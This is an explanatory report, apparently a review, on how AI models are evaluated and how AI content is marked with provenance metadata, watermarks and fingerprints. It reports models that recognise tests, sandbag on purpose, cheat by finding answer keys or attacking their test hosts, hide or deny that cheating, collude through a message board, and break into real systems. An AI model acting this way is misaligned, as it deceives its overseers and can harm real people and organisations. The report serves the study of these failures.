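Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in ten million conversations. A service that handled a billion conversations could expect about 100 such events, but a simulation of a million would have only about a 10 per cent chance of containing even one. By the rule of three, a company would need about 30 million conversations without such an event to rule out a rate that high with 95 per cent confidence. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

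Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that seem likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This could give a better estimate from the same number of conversations, but only if the company can identify risky conversations and already has some to replay. A model with a new ability will get requests that nobody had a reason to make before. The researchers therefore still want red-teaming and other targeted tests for rare, severe failures.

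Researchers can also use the method to look for misbehaviour that nobody has thought of. The team ran an automated search through a simulation of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the search would have revealed calculator hacking before that model's release. This is only modest evidence, because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. That result rules out new types more common than about 3 in 100,000 replies, if the search catches everything that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

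### Field tests

The best independent evidence comes from field testing, in which researchers watch people use a system for ordinary purposes under partly controlled conditions. Companies have long used similar methods for other technology, but *Reality Check* (2025) describes their use in evaluating AI as relatively new.

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot of NIST's programme of the same name. NIST put seven applications from five organisations through scripted tests, red-teaming and field tests to see whether the three gave similar results. The applications had to describe television series without giving away the plot, plan meals or plan trips.

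*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) gives scores from 0 to 10 for three of the applications, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application does not work as it should. The scores are based on the judgements of trained annotators and of the testers, who included 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers.

| Application | Scripted tests | Red-teaming | Field tests |
|---|---|---|---|
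| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The trip planner and the television guide did better in the scripted tests than in the field tests, while the meal planner did much worse. A company could not have corrected for this by assuming that scripted tests always overrate or always underrate a product.

The meal planner's script helps to explain the gap. NIST used eight prompts, most of them about making hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one with the words "the more raw, the better". The field testers planned meals to suit their own diets and preferences. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the scripted prompts may not have resembled real use, that the application may handle isolated automated prompts badly, or that users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed. The pilot cannot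 show which explanation is right.

Field testers and annotators disagreed about the television guide. The testers' answers gave it the best possible score for avoiding spoilers, while the annotators' score for broken rules was 3.26. Some of that difference may come from NIST's definition of a violation, which also included withholding information the application was allowed to give. But someone who has not seen a series may also fail to recognise that the chatbot has revealed the ending. People who ask a chatbot about an illness may likewise fail to recognise a wrong answer.

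The pilot was too small to support many conclusions. Greenberg and colleagues warn against using it to rank models, partly because the scores have no measure of uncertainty. The testers were also carrying out assigned tasks, so even the field tests only approximate what happens after a release. NIST hopes ARIA's field tests will eventually show "whether, how often, and for whom" using a system does good or harm, but that would require far more participants than the pilot had.

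### Benchmarks and actual harm

None of these studies shows whether models with better safety scores hurt fewer people after release. Finding out would require safety scores for many models, a count of the harmful incidents involving each, and a measure of how much people used each one. Without the usage data, a popular model could look dangerous simply because it has more users. We know of no published study that makes this comparison.

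The records needed to compare test results with behaviour after release are poor. Rao and colleagues, who gathered the views of about 200 outside experts for NIST, describe several public databases of AI incidents, each with its own rules for what to include. One workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and developers often do not know what their business customers do with a model. Even inside a company, establishing which answers were wrong can be slow and expensive. User surveys are of limited help, because many users ignore them and those who respond may mostly be the unhappy ones.

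Problems emerge after release despite extensive testing. Rao and colleagues list invented facts, security breaches and excessive flattery. The last of these led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. These cases show that tests can miss problems, but not how often, because nobody reports harms that did not occur.

Evidence is most limited for models that make images, audio and video. Williams and colleagues studied written replies and excluded conversations with attachments, and the ARIA applications were text chatbots. No comparable check of forecasts for image, audio or video generators is known. In principle, a company could replay last month's picture requests with its new image model before release, count the nude pictures of real people, and repeat the count after release. It would need a grader that can recognise a real person's face, and it still wouldn't know where the pictures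 went after users downloaded them.

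## What happens when a model recognises the test or breaks its rules?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would with a real customer, so the company underestimates the danger. On a test of dangerous abilities, it may do badly on purpose (sandbagging) and look less capable than it is. A model may also take a shortcut that breaks the test's rules, such as finding the answer key, and get credit for a task it cannot do.

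### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. To measure it, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from ordinary use or from a test. The model labelled as tests 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. It recognised private tests as easily as public ones, so it was not simply remembering questions from its training data.

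The model seems to have recognised most of the tests by their format, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

In the worst case, a model would misbehave only in conversations it did not classify as tests. If it distinguished tests from real conversations as well as GPT-5.2 did, it would misbehave in at most 1.1 per cent of conventional test runs but in about 95 per cent of real conversations. Nobody has found a model that does this, but a conventional test could hardly detect one.

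The forecasting method described in the previous section, which replays real conversations, largely avoids the problem. On all three of the researchers' measures of evaluation awareness, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. But testers still have to invent rare, dangerous situations, such as a chance for the model to disable its own monitoring.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

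GPT-5.2 recognised the tests when asked to look for them, but a model may not do so unprompted, for example while solving a maths problem. Williams and colleagues searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while it worked and found explicit statements that it was in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples from such tests, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of recognition in the internal activity of six open-weight models. Using 16 pairs of prompts, they first compared each model's activity when it was told that it was talking to a real user with its activity when it was told that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then checked whether the same difference in activity separated real conversations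 from benchmark questions.

The signal distinguished benchmark questions from real messages moderately well in every model. At the best layer, it would rank a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random real message more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to benchmark questions contained no suggestion that the question might be a test. Models were also not noticeably more likely to mention being tested when the signal was strongest.

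The models may have recognised the tests without saying so, or the signal may have reflected something simpler, such as the style of a benchmark question. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the simpler explanation. Several models that had seemed able to spot tests did no better than chance once the researchers included real requests written like benchmark questions and test questions written casually.

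Nayan and colleagues also tested whether behaviour changed by giving 35 open models the same 200 harmful requests with different introductions. Another model judged the answers. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the plain requests, but 13.2 per cent when told that a grader would assess the response. A company that announced its test this way would therefore underestimate compliance with harmful requests by nearly five percentage points.

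But compliance fell even further, to 12.2 per cent, when the introduction said the situation was real, so the models were not simply behaving well for a grader. Perhaps any sentence that stresses the consequences makes them more cautious. The effect also varied widely, and only 21 of the 140 combinations of model and introduction showed a statistically significant change. A model's skill at spotting tests poorly predicted most of the other things the researchers measured.

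These were fairly small models, and the researchers told them about the grader rather than letting them discover it. The best evidence for a leading model comes from an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found internal features that became active when the model was in staged scenarios, and then suppressed those features. The model mentioned much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. The increase suggests that recognising the tests had been improving the model's results, although suppressing the features may have had other effects too.

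Recognising a test may not change a model's behaviour much. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reported that the model voiced awareness of being tested much more than earlier models did, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which the model complied with a request even though its internal activity suggested that it took the scenario for a fake test of whether it would refuse. If it would have refused a real user, the test exaggerated the danger.

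When a model often recognises that it is being tested, testers may therefore be unable to tell in which direction their results are wrong. For example, *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review of the field, reports that Apollo Research saw so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

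Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16 per cent of samples, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. The newer model may recognise fewer tests, or it may just mention them less often.

### Hiding ability

Sandbagging matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score can lead to weaker safeguards. In an example from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI told its o3 model, released in 2025, that a high score on a set of questions would stop its deployment. The finished model deliberately did badly in 10.8 per cent of samples, up from 1.7 per cent at an earlier stage of training. The more recent GPT-5.5 answered correctly when Apollo gave it a similar reason to fail.

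A model that is good at sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, is hard to catch. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team of researchers trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team questioned the models, examined their internal activity and trained them further, but could not reliably tell which ones were sandbagging.

Training the sandbagging models on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently restored their full performance, whereas changing the prompts did not work reliably. The training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards does not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A company that only wants to know how capable its model is can still use the higher score. However, the researchers had built these sandbaggers themselves, and a model that learned to sandbag in ordinary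 training might be harder to correct.

Companies also look for sandbagging by reading transcripts. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had another model examine 800 transcripts from tests of biological, chemical and cyber abilities, and found no sign of sandbagging that would have affected the results. If the examining model could catch every case, the rule of three would put the rate in such transcripts below about 0.4 per cent. The auditing game is a reason to doubt that it could catch them all, and Anthropic calls the check "lightweight".

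### Forbidden shortcuts

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of five leading models that had taken its cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model has to break into a simulated system and find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. Breaking in is allowed, but only within the limits of the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking an action outside the task's scope, or explicitly against its rules, to reach the goal by a shortcut or other unintended solution. Cheating in this sense does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

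Some models searched the internet for a published solution. Others attacked the computer they were running on instead of the target, or probed the testing software to see whether it would leak the answer. Nobody had prompted them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for each model, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports 475 runs per model.

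| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

Each model had only 475 runs, so chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table, about 67 runs compared with 37. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, and AISI thinks the way developers train their models matters a great deal.

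These rates are lower bounds because the language model that searched the transcripts for cheating may have missed some attempts. AISI revised this automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms and estimated how much it missed by testing it on cheating that people had found. That estimate cannot cover kinds of cheating that people also overlook. The rates count attempts, so they do not show how many tests a model passed by cheating.

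When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since they often acknowledged the action but said it was allowed.

The models' written reasoning was also an unreliable guide to whether they would cheat. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which decides when to write out its reasoning, wrote none for the cheating action in 87 per cent of cases. In other cases, a model's reasoning discussed whether a step would be cheating, and the model then took that step.

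Anthropic found a similar lack of openness when it left solutions to coding tasks where its models could find them. In 70.1 per cent of cases, Claude Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user. A tester who sees only the finished code could easily mistake a copied solution for the model's own work.

### One model, three scores

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating disrupted METR's attempt to measure its time horizon, here the length of task that the model would complete half the time. On one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software.

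METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, but the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the most informative long tasks had no data left.

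An example shows why the scoring rule can matter so much. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 80 per cent if it counts as success and 60 per cent if the tester discards those five tasks. The time horizon is therefore below 20 hours under the first rule and above it under the other two. The tester wants to know how many of the five tasks the model could have solved honestly, and none of the rules measures that.

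METR did not consider any of its three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models and that it could not fully automate AI research. METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, although METR says the company's review did not change METR's conclusions.

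METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch this, it would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies. METR might worry more about a future model that showed much less bad behaviour, because that model might have learned to hide it. A traditional test before release cannot distinguish hidden misbehaviour from a real improvement, and METR says evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell the difference.

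### How far checking by hand can help

AISI says the cheating it found has not inflated its published results. Its staff read the transcripts of all its published capability tests, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated in them without being caught. METR's review of GPT-5.4 showed that reading transcripts is a serious safeguard.

But reviewers may have missed some cheating. To give a stronger assurance, AISI would need to estimate how much they miss, which it could do by planting known examples among the transcripts. AISI expects cheating to become harder to detect as models find less obvious shortcuts, and it warns that faster releases may leave evaluators too little time to check properly.

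### Tests that reached real systems

A configuration error made the task in one of AISI's cyber tests impossible. The model kept trying, and wrote and ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

More serious incidents came to light in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test run 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, such as trying to insert malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

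AISI wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. With that access, the agents did not have to break out of a closed environment. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Errors in the instructions made some runs seem impossible to solve within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. These conditions differ greatly from public use, so the incident cannot show how often customers would see such behaviour.

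Even within the test, 10 in 122 is hard to interpret as a rate because the runs were not independent trials. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the unauthorised actions also came from one agent's sustained effort.

OpenAI's agents were also taking a cybersecurity test when they attacked Hugging Face that month. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating through a message board. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

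Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cyber tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. They discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The danger was the reverse of ordinary evaluation awareness, because the models wrongly believed that their actions would have no real consequences.

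Anthropic has since added a measure of this behaviour to its automated tests, and Mythos 5.1 did significantly better on it than Mythos 5. The company also raised its assessment of the risk that misaligned models will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

AISI is introducing live monitoring, checks that each task can be solved as intended, and tighter control of internet access. Tighter control should make the tests safer to run, but if it keeps a model from tools that a real attacker could use, the results may underestimate what the model can do.

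## How do signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints work?

Before the user downloads the chatbot's picture of the collapsed bridge, the hypothetical company can attach a signed record to the file, hide a watermark in the pixels and store a fingerprint of the picture in a database. The newspaper editor may receive the original file, a compressed copy or a screenshot, and a method that works on one may fail on another.

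### The signed record

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit under the Linux Foundation. Its records, known to users as Content Credentials, work with common image, video, audio and document files. A camera can sign a photograph in much the same way as a chatbot signs a generated picture.

Such a record is called a manifest. According to C2PA, it contains a set of assertions, a claim and a signature. Assertions are statements about the file. For the bridge picture, one assertion would state that the chatbot created it and that the source was an AI model. Others might hold a thumbnail or list later edits.

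One assertion must tie the manifest to this particular file, a link C2PA calls a hard binding. The company's software creates it by running the file's data through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single pixel gives a different hash, and nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same hash. The calculation can leave out the part of the file that holds the manifest, since a record cannot contain its own hash.

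The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, and the software signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but producing it requires the private key. If someone changes an assertion from "made by AI" to "taken with a camera", it no longer matches its hash in the claim. If they also update the hash, the claim no longer matches the signature.

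However, he could create his own key pair and sign a new manifest in the company's name. Certificates are meant to prevent this. A certificate authority confirms that a public key belongs to a particular signer, and C2PA keeps a Trust List of the authorities it accepts. C2PA (2025) chose an established certificate standard to make the records easier for existing systems to adopt. The current list is fairly new, and C2PA froze an interim one on January 1, 2026.

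Certificates expire, and authorities can revoke them. A company can therefore add a time stamp from another trusted organisation to show that its certificate was valid when it signed the picture. A checker can then accept the signature years later.

### What a valid signature vouches for

When the editor uploads the file to a public checker, she can get one of three results, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). "Valid" means nobody has changed the picture or its record since it was signed, but the signer may not be on the Trust List. "Trusted" means the file is valid and the signer is on the list. If the checker finds no credentials, the file may never have had any or may have lost them.

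C2PA says that provenance information alone cannot establish whether content is "true, accurate or factual". For example, a trusted news agency's signature on a genuine photograph of a bridge collapse would remain valid if someone posted the file with a caption giving the wrong country and year.

The signer also vouches for only part of the manifest. The standard separates "created" assertions, which count as the signer's own statements, from "gathered" ones, such as information a person typed in. If a camera stores a location in a photograph's ordinary metadata, the hash may protect that location from later changes, but the signer does not vouch for it unless the signer repeats it in a created assertion. The core standard does not cover people's identities, partly to protect privacy. The bridge picture's record would therefore identify the company's software but not necessarily the user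 who asked for the picture.

If the user edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a new manifest and normally keeps the old one. A later checker usually cannot test the old hash because the file no longer contains the original pixels, so it has to rely on the editing program's record that the old manifest was valid at the time of the edit. If the user instead crops the picture in a program that doesn't support the standard and then opens it in one that does, whoever signs the new manifest implicitly vouches for the crop.

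People can also remove sensitive assertions from earlier manifests. For example, a human rights group might delete details that identify the person who filmed a police beating. The new manifest must record the removal, and people may not remove the hash or the list of edits.

Signed metadata works only if it stays with the file. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many programs discard it when they export a picture. A watermark can survive both because it is part of the picture.

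### A signal in the pixels

Google's watermark for images uses two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a copy with tiny changes. The decoder scores any picture for how likely it is to contain the mark. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trains the two together.

In each round of training, the encoder marks a picture, and a program then alters both the marked copy and the unmarked original as a user might, for example by cropping, rotating or compressing them. The decoder judges which one has the mark. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average of

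loss(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

Here x is the picture, f the encoder, τ a random alteration and g the decoder. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The visible difference between the original and the marked copy, d, must stay below a limit, ε. Because the networks are trained together, the encoder learns to make changes that the decoder can still recognise after the alterations. The developers then use a large set of unmarked pictures to choose the score at which a picture counts as marked, so that false alarms are rare.

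The mark can also carry a message, or payload, which might identify the model that made the picture or the customer who used the model. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners can hold 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture.

Developers have to trade visibility, capacity and durability against one another. A stronger signal survives more editing but is easier to see, and a longer message is harder to recover in full. If the decoder read each bit correctly 99 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 136 bits right only about 25 per cent of the time (0.99^136). Developers can store the same information more than once to correct errors, but this leaves less room for other information.

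Visibility is the hardest of the three to measure. Members of Google's team compare marked and unmarked copies side by side, and the target is for them to pick out the marked one 40% to 60% of the time. Outside raters see one picture at a time and look for flaws. The team considers the mark invisible if the raters do not find significantly more flaws in marked pictures than in unmarked ones. Logos, line drawings and nearly uniform images are hard to mark invisibly because they have little detail to hide a signal in. Developers can choose not to mark such pictures, so even a company that normally uses watermarks may release some images without one.

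Google adds its watermark after the picture is finished, so one encoder can work with all of its image models. Developers can also build the watermark into the generator. Stable Signature, for example, retrains the last part of an image model so that every picture it makes carries the watermark, but this method cannot mark existing pictures.

Similar methods work for sound and video. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) describes AudioSeal, which also trains two networks together and accounts for how some sounds mask others in human hearing. Its detector can locate the marked parts of a recording.

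### A signal in the choice of words

A text watermark has to influence which words the model chooses. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a method that researchers still use, for example in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026).

A language model writes one token at a time. For each one, it scores every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, and converts the scores into probabilities. Before each choice, the watermarking program uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list that look random to anyone without the key. It then adds a fixed amount, δ, to the score of every green token. The model can still choose a red token, but it chooses green ones more often than it otherwise would.

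A detector with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens. It needs neither the model nor the user's prompt. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green each time, unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones by chance. If the detector finds g of them, it calculates

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce.

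Suppose a text has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green. Unmarked text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07. If the detector finds 130, the z-score is 30/7.07, or 4.24. Under a normal approximation, about one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

This calculation assumes that each token has an independent chance of being green, which is not true of repetitive text. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name 40 times gets 40 green tokens from one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports more false alarms from the z-test than the theory predicts, so the real rate may be higher than one in 90,000.

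Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the watermark on about 500 continuations of news-like text, each 200 tokens long. With half the vocabulary green and δ set to 2, the marked texts averaged 159.5 green tokens. The detector, which required a z-score above 4, caught 98.4 per cent of them. It mainly missed predictable text. *BiMark* (2025), which builds on this method, also links missed watermarks to predictability.

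Predictable text is hard to watermark because the model usually has only one likely next word. Setting δ to 2 multiplies the weight of each green token by about 7.4. If the model is choosing between two equally likely words and only one is green, the probability of the green one rises from 50 to 88 per cent. But if a red word has a probability of 99.9 per cent, the combined probability of all the alternatives rises only from 0.1 to at most 0.7 per cent. The model will nearly always write "Obama" after "Barack", whether "Obama" is green or red. Computer code and familiar quotations contain many such cases. A much larger δ would put more green tokens into them, but it would also make the model write faulty code or misquote people.

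Short texts give the detector too little evidence. With half the vocabulary green, even a text of T tokens that are all green has a z of √T, so it needs at least 16 tokens to reach 4. A more realistic message of 40 tokens might have 26 green ones, the same proportion as in the 200-token example. Its z would be 1.90, which about one in 35 unmarked texts would reach. At that proportion, the message would need about 178 tokens to reach 4.

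C2PA can also attach a signed record to plain text using invisible Unicode characters. This works however short or predictable the text is, but a retyped copy will not contain the record.

### Finding a lost record

A fingerprint identifies content without changing it. The company computes a compact description of the bridge picture and stores it in a database. If a copy turns up later, a program computes the copy's fingerprint and looks for a close match. Similar pictures should have similar fingerprints, whereas even the smallest change to a file gives an unrelated cryptographic hash. Meta's PDQ shrinks a picture to a grid of 64 by 64 brightness values and summarises the broad pattern of light and dark in 256 bits. Compressing the picture should change few of those bits.

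A checker can use a watermark or a fingerprint to find a missing manifest, and C2PA calls either one a soft binding when it is used this way. The company must first have stored a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If the editor has only a screenshot of the bridge picture, a checker can read an identifier from the watermark, or search for the fingerprint, and retrieve the manifest. The editor then learns that the chatbot made the picture and when.

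The hash in the recovered manifest will not match her screenshot, because it was computed from the original file. She therefore knows where the picture came from but not whether someone has edited it since. If the manifest includes a thumbnail, she can compare it with her screenshot by eye. C2PA does not allow a soft binding to replace the hash.

In September 2026, C2PA's list of soft-binding methods contained 44 watermarks and 9 fingerprints. Fingerprints can cover an archive of old photographs that nobody watermarked, but false matches become more common as the database grows. If two unrelated pictures match once in ten million comparisons, a search through ten million stored pictures will produce one false match on average. Gowal and colleagues suggest keeping fingerprints only for a limited time, partly to reduce false matches and partly to reduce storage costs.

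Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that reconstructed recognisable images from some fingerprints, including PDQ fingerprints. This could be a privacy problem because a manifest may contain a fingerprint that anyone with the manifest can read.

Combining the methods can make up for some of their individual weaknesses. For example, a checker could require a picture to have the right watermark and match a stored fingerprint, so that copying the watermark onto another picture would not be enough to pass.

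### Guessing without a mark

If nobody marked or recorded a picture in advance, the editor can still try a classifier, a program trained on examples of AI-made and other content to estimate which kind a new file resembles. Its answer is a guess based on traces that the generator happened to leave, whereas a watermark detector looks for a signal that someone added on purpose.

Gowal and colleagues consider classifiers generally less reliable than provenance methods. Even a correct classification usually does not show which system made the image, and better generators may leave fewer traces. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated detectors remain seriously vulnerable to ordinary file processing. People are not a good substitute, since participants in a 2025 Microsoft study identified AI-generated images correctly only 62 per cent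 of the time.

Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Watermarking* that people often use the term in public debate to mean metadata and classifiers as well as watermarks. A politician who promises "AI watermarking" could therefore mean signed metadata, which is lost in a screenshot, or a classifier that estimates whether content is AI-generated.

### Who marks what today

Google and OpenAI now both use the SynthID watermark for images. Google puts it on all the images its AI models generate, and had marked more than ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. OpenAI adopted it in May 2026 alongside C2PA's signed records, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). OpenAI has since extended the programme to other types of content.

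| Content | Known use by Google and OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Images | Google: SynthID. OpenAI: SynthID and C2PA records |
| Video | Google: SynthID |
| Audio | OpenAI: SynthID, announced July 31, 2026 |
| Text | OpenAI: provenance measures in the EU, announced October 5, 2026 |

OpenAI applies these marks only to "supported" images and audio, and coverage can vary by product, file type and export method.

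Text came last. Fábrega and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI decided against watermarking ChatGPT's text in 2024, partly because it might reduce use of the product. OpenAI made its October change to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form but does not prescribe a technique. For systems on the market before August 2, 2026, this requirement took effect on December 2.

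C2PA's records have also spread beyond these two companies. By May 14, 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance programme. The programme began in June 2025 and checks that products follow the standard and meet its security requirements. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and the programme had a queue. Other products may use the standard without passing, but their records may not work with every checker.

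OpenAI's public checker looks only for marks from the company's own tools. OpenAI warns that "not detected" does not show that a file is free of AI content. The file may come from an older OpenAI model or another company's model, or its marks may have been lost or damaged.

Watermarks are especially hard to enforce on open-weight models because anyone running a private copy controls every step. They can leave out a separate watermark encoder like Google's, or replace the program that chooses the tokens and applies the green list. A mark built into the weights, as in Stable Signature, is harder to avoid, but retraining the weights may remove it.

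Signatures and fingerprints do not solve the problem either. A developer cannot safely include its private key in the download, because anyone could then use it to sign any picture. Without the key, a private copy cannot sign in the developer's name, and the developer cannot fingerprint pictures it never sees. Zhang and colleagues note that a hosted service's usage rules and logs do not carry over to a private copy. Such copies are common, and Meta reported in March 2025 that its open-weight Llama models had passed a billion downloads. Someone who wants to pass off the bridge picture as a photograph can therefore use a generator that leaves no mark, so the editor cannot treat a missing mark as evidence that the picture is real.

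## Can provenance marks be removed, forged or misread?

Provenance marks often survive ordinary handling, but no known mark reliably survives a skilled attacker. Before the picture of the collapsed bridge reaches the newspaper editor, people may have compressed it, cropped it and edited it with AI without thinking about its watermark. Someone who wants to pass it off as a photograph may also have tried to remove the watermark or attach a false record.

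### Marks lost by accident

Compression does little damage to the best current watermarks. Kazempourradi and colleagues marked 85 images with openly available watermarks and saved them as JPEGs at a common quality setting. PixelSeal, which they rated best overall for images, kept 98.8 per cent of the bits in its hidden message. One version of TrustMark, which can correct some errors, recovered the exact message from every image.

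Cropping did more harm. When the researchers kept only the middle quarter of each picture, TrustMark got about 51 per cent of its bits right, little better than guessing, and PixelSeal got 82.6 per cent. WAM, which looks for the mark in each part of the picture separately, got 96.4 per cent.

The number of bits that must survive depends on whether the checker is looking for a known message or reading an unknown one. After compression, every PixelSeal image passed a test for one particular expected message, but only 31.8 per cent returned all 256 bits correctly. A company could therefore have confirmed that the bridge picture carried the mark it had added, but a checker who needed to read an unknown identifier to look up a lost record would usually have failed at that compression setting.

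The best audio watermark, AudioSeal, kept 99.7 per cent of its bits after MP3 compression. One version of it dropped to chance after telephone-quality sampling, while another kept 99.9 per cent. For video, the two leading methods each fell below the benchmark's passing mark of 95 per cent on one of six clips at their default strength. A stronger signal fixed this, although one of the two, Video Seal, did worse at its highest setting than at a moderate one. Six clips are too few to say which method is better.

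Fingerprints also miss many copies. The researchers allowed one false match in ten million comparisons and altered the images in 35 ways, some of them drastic, such as rotating a picture or pasting it onto another. The best fingerprint matched 75.5 per cent of the altered copies, and the best one licensed for commercial use matched 65 per cent. In a test that combined a watermark with fingerprints, at least one method succeeded for 69 per cent of the image copies. Adding a watermark also changed one standard fingerprint so much that 62 per cent of the images no longer matched their originals, so a company that uses both should probably fingerprint the watermarked copy.

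AI editing is harder for a watermark to survive than compression, because many editors add noise to the whole picture and then rebuild it, even if the user only asked for a greyer sky. In *Editing Away the Evidence*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that the rebuilding tends to remove a faint watermark along with the noise. But their figures for watermark survival are hypothetical, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

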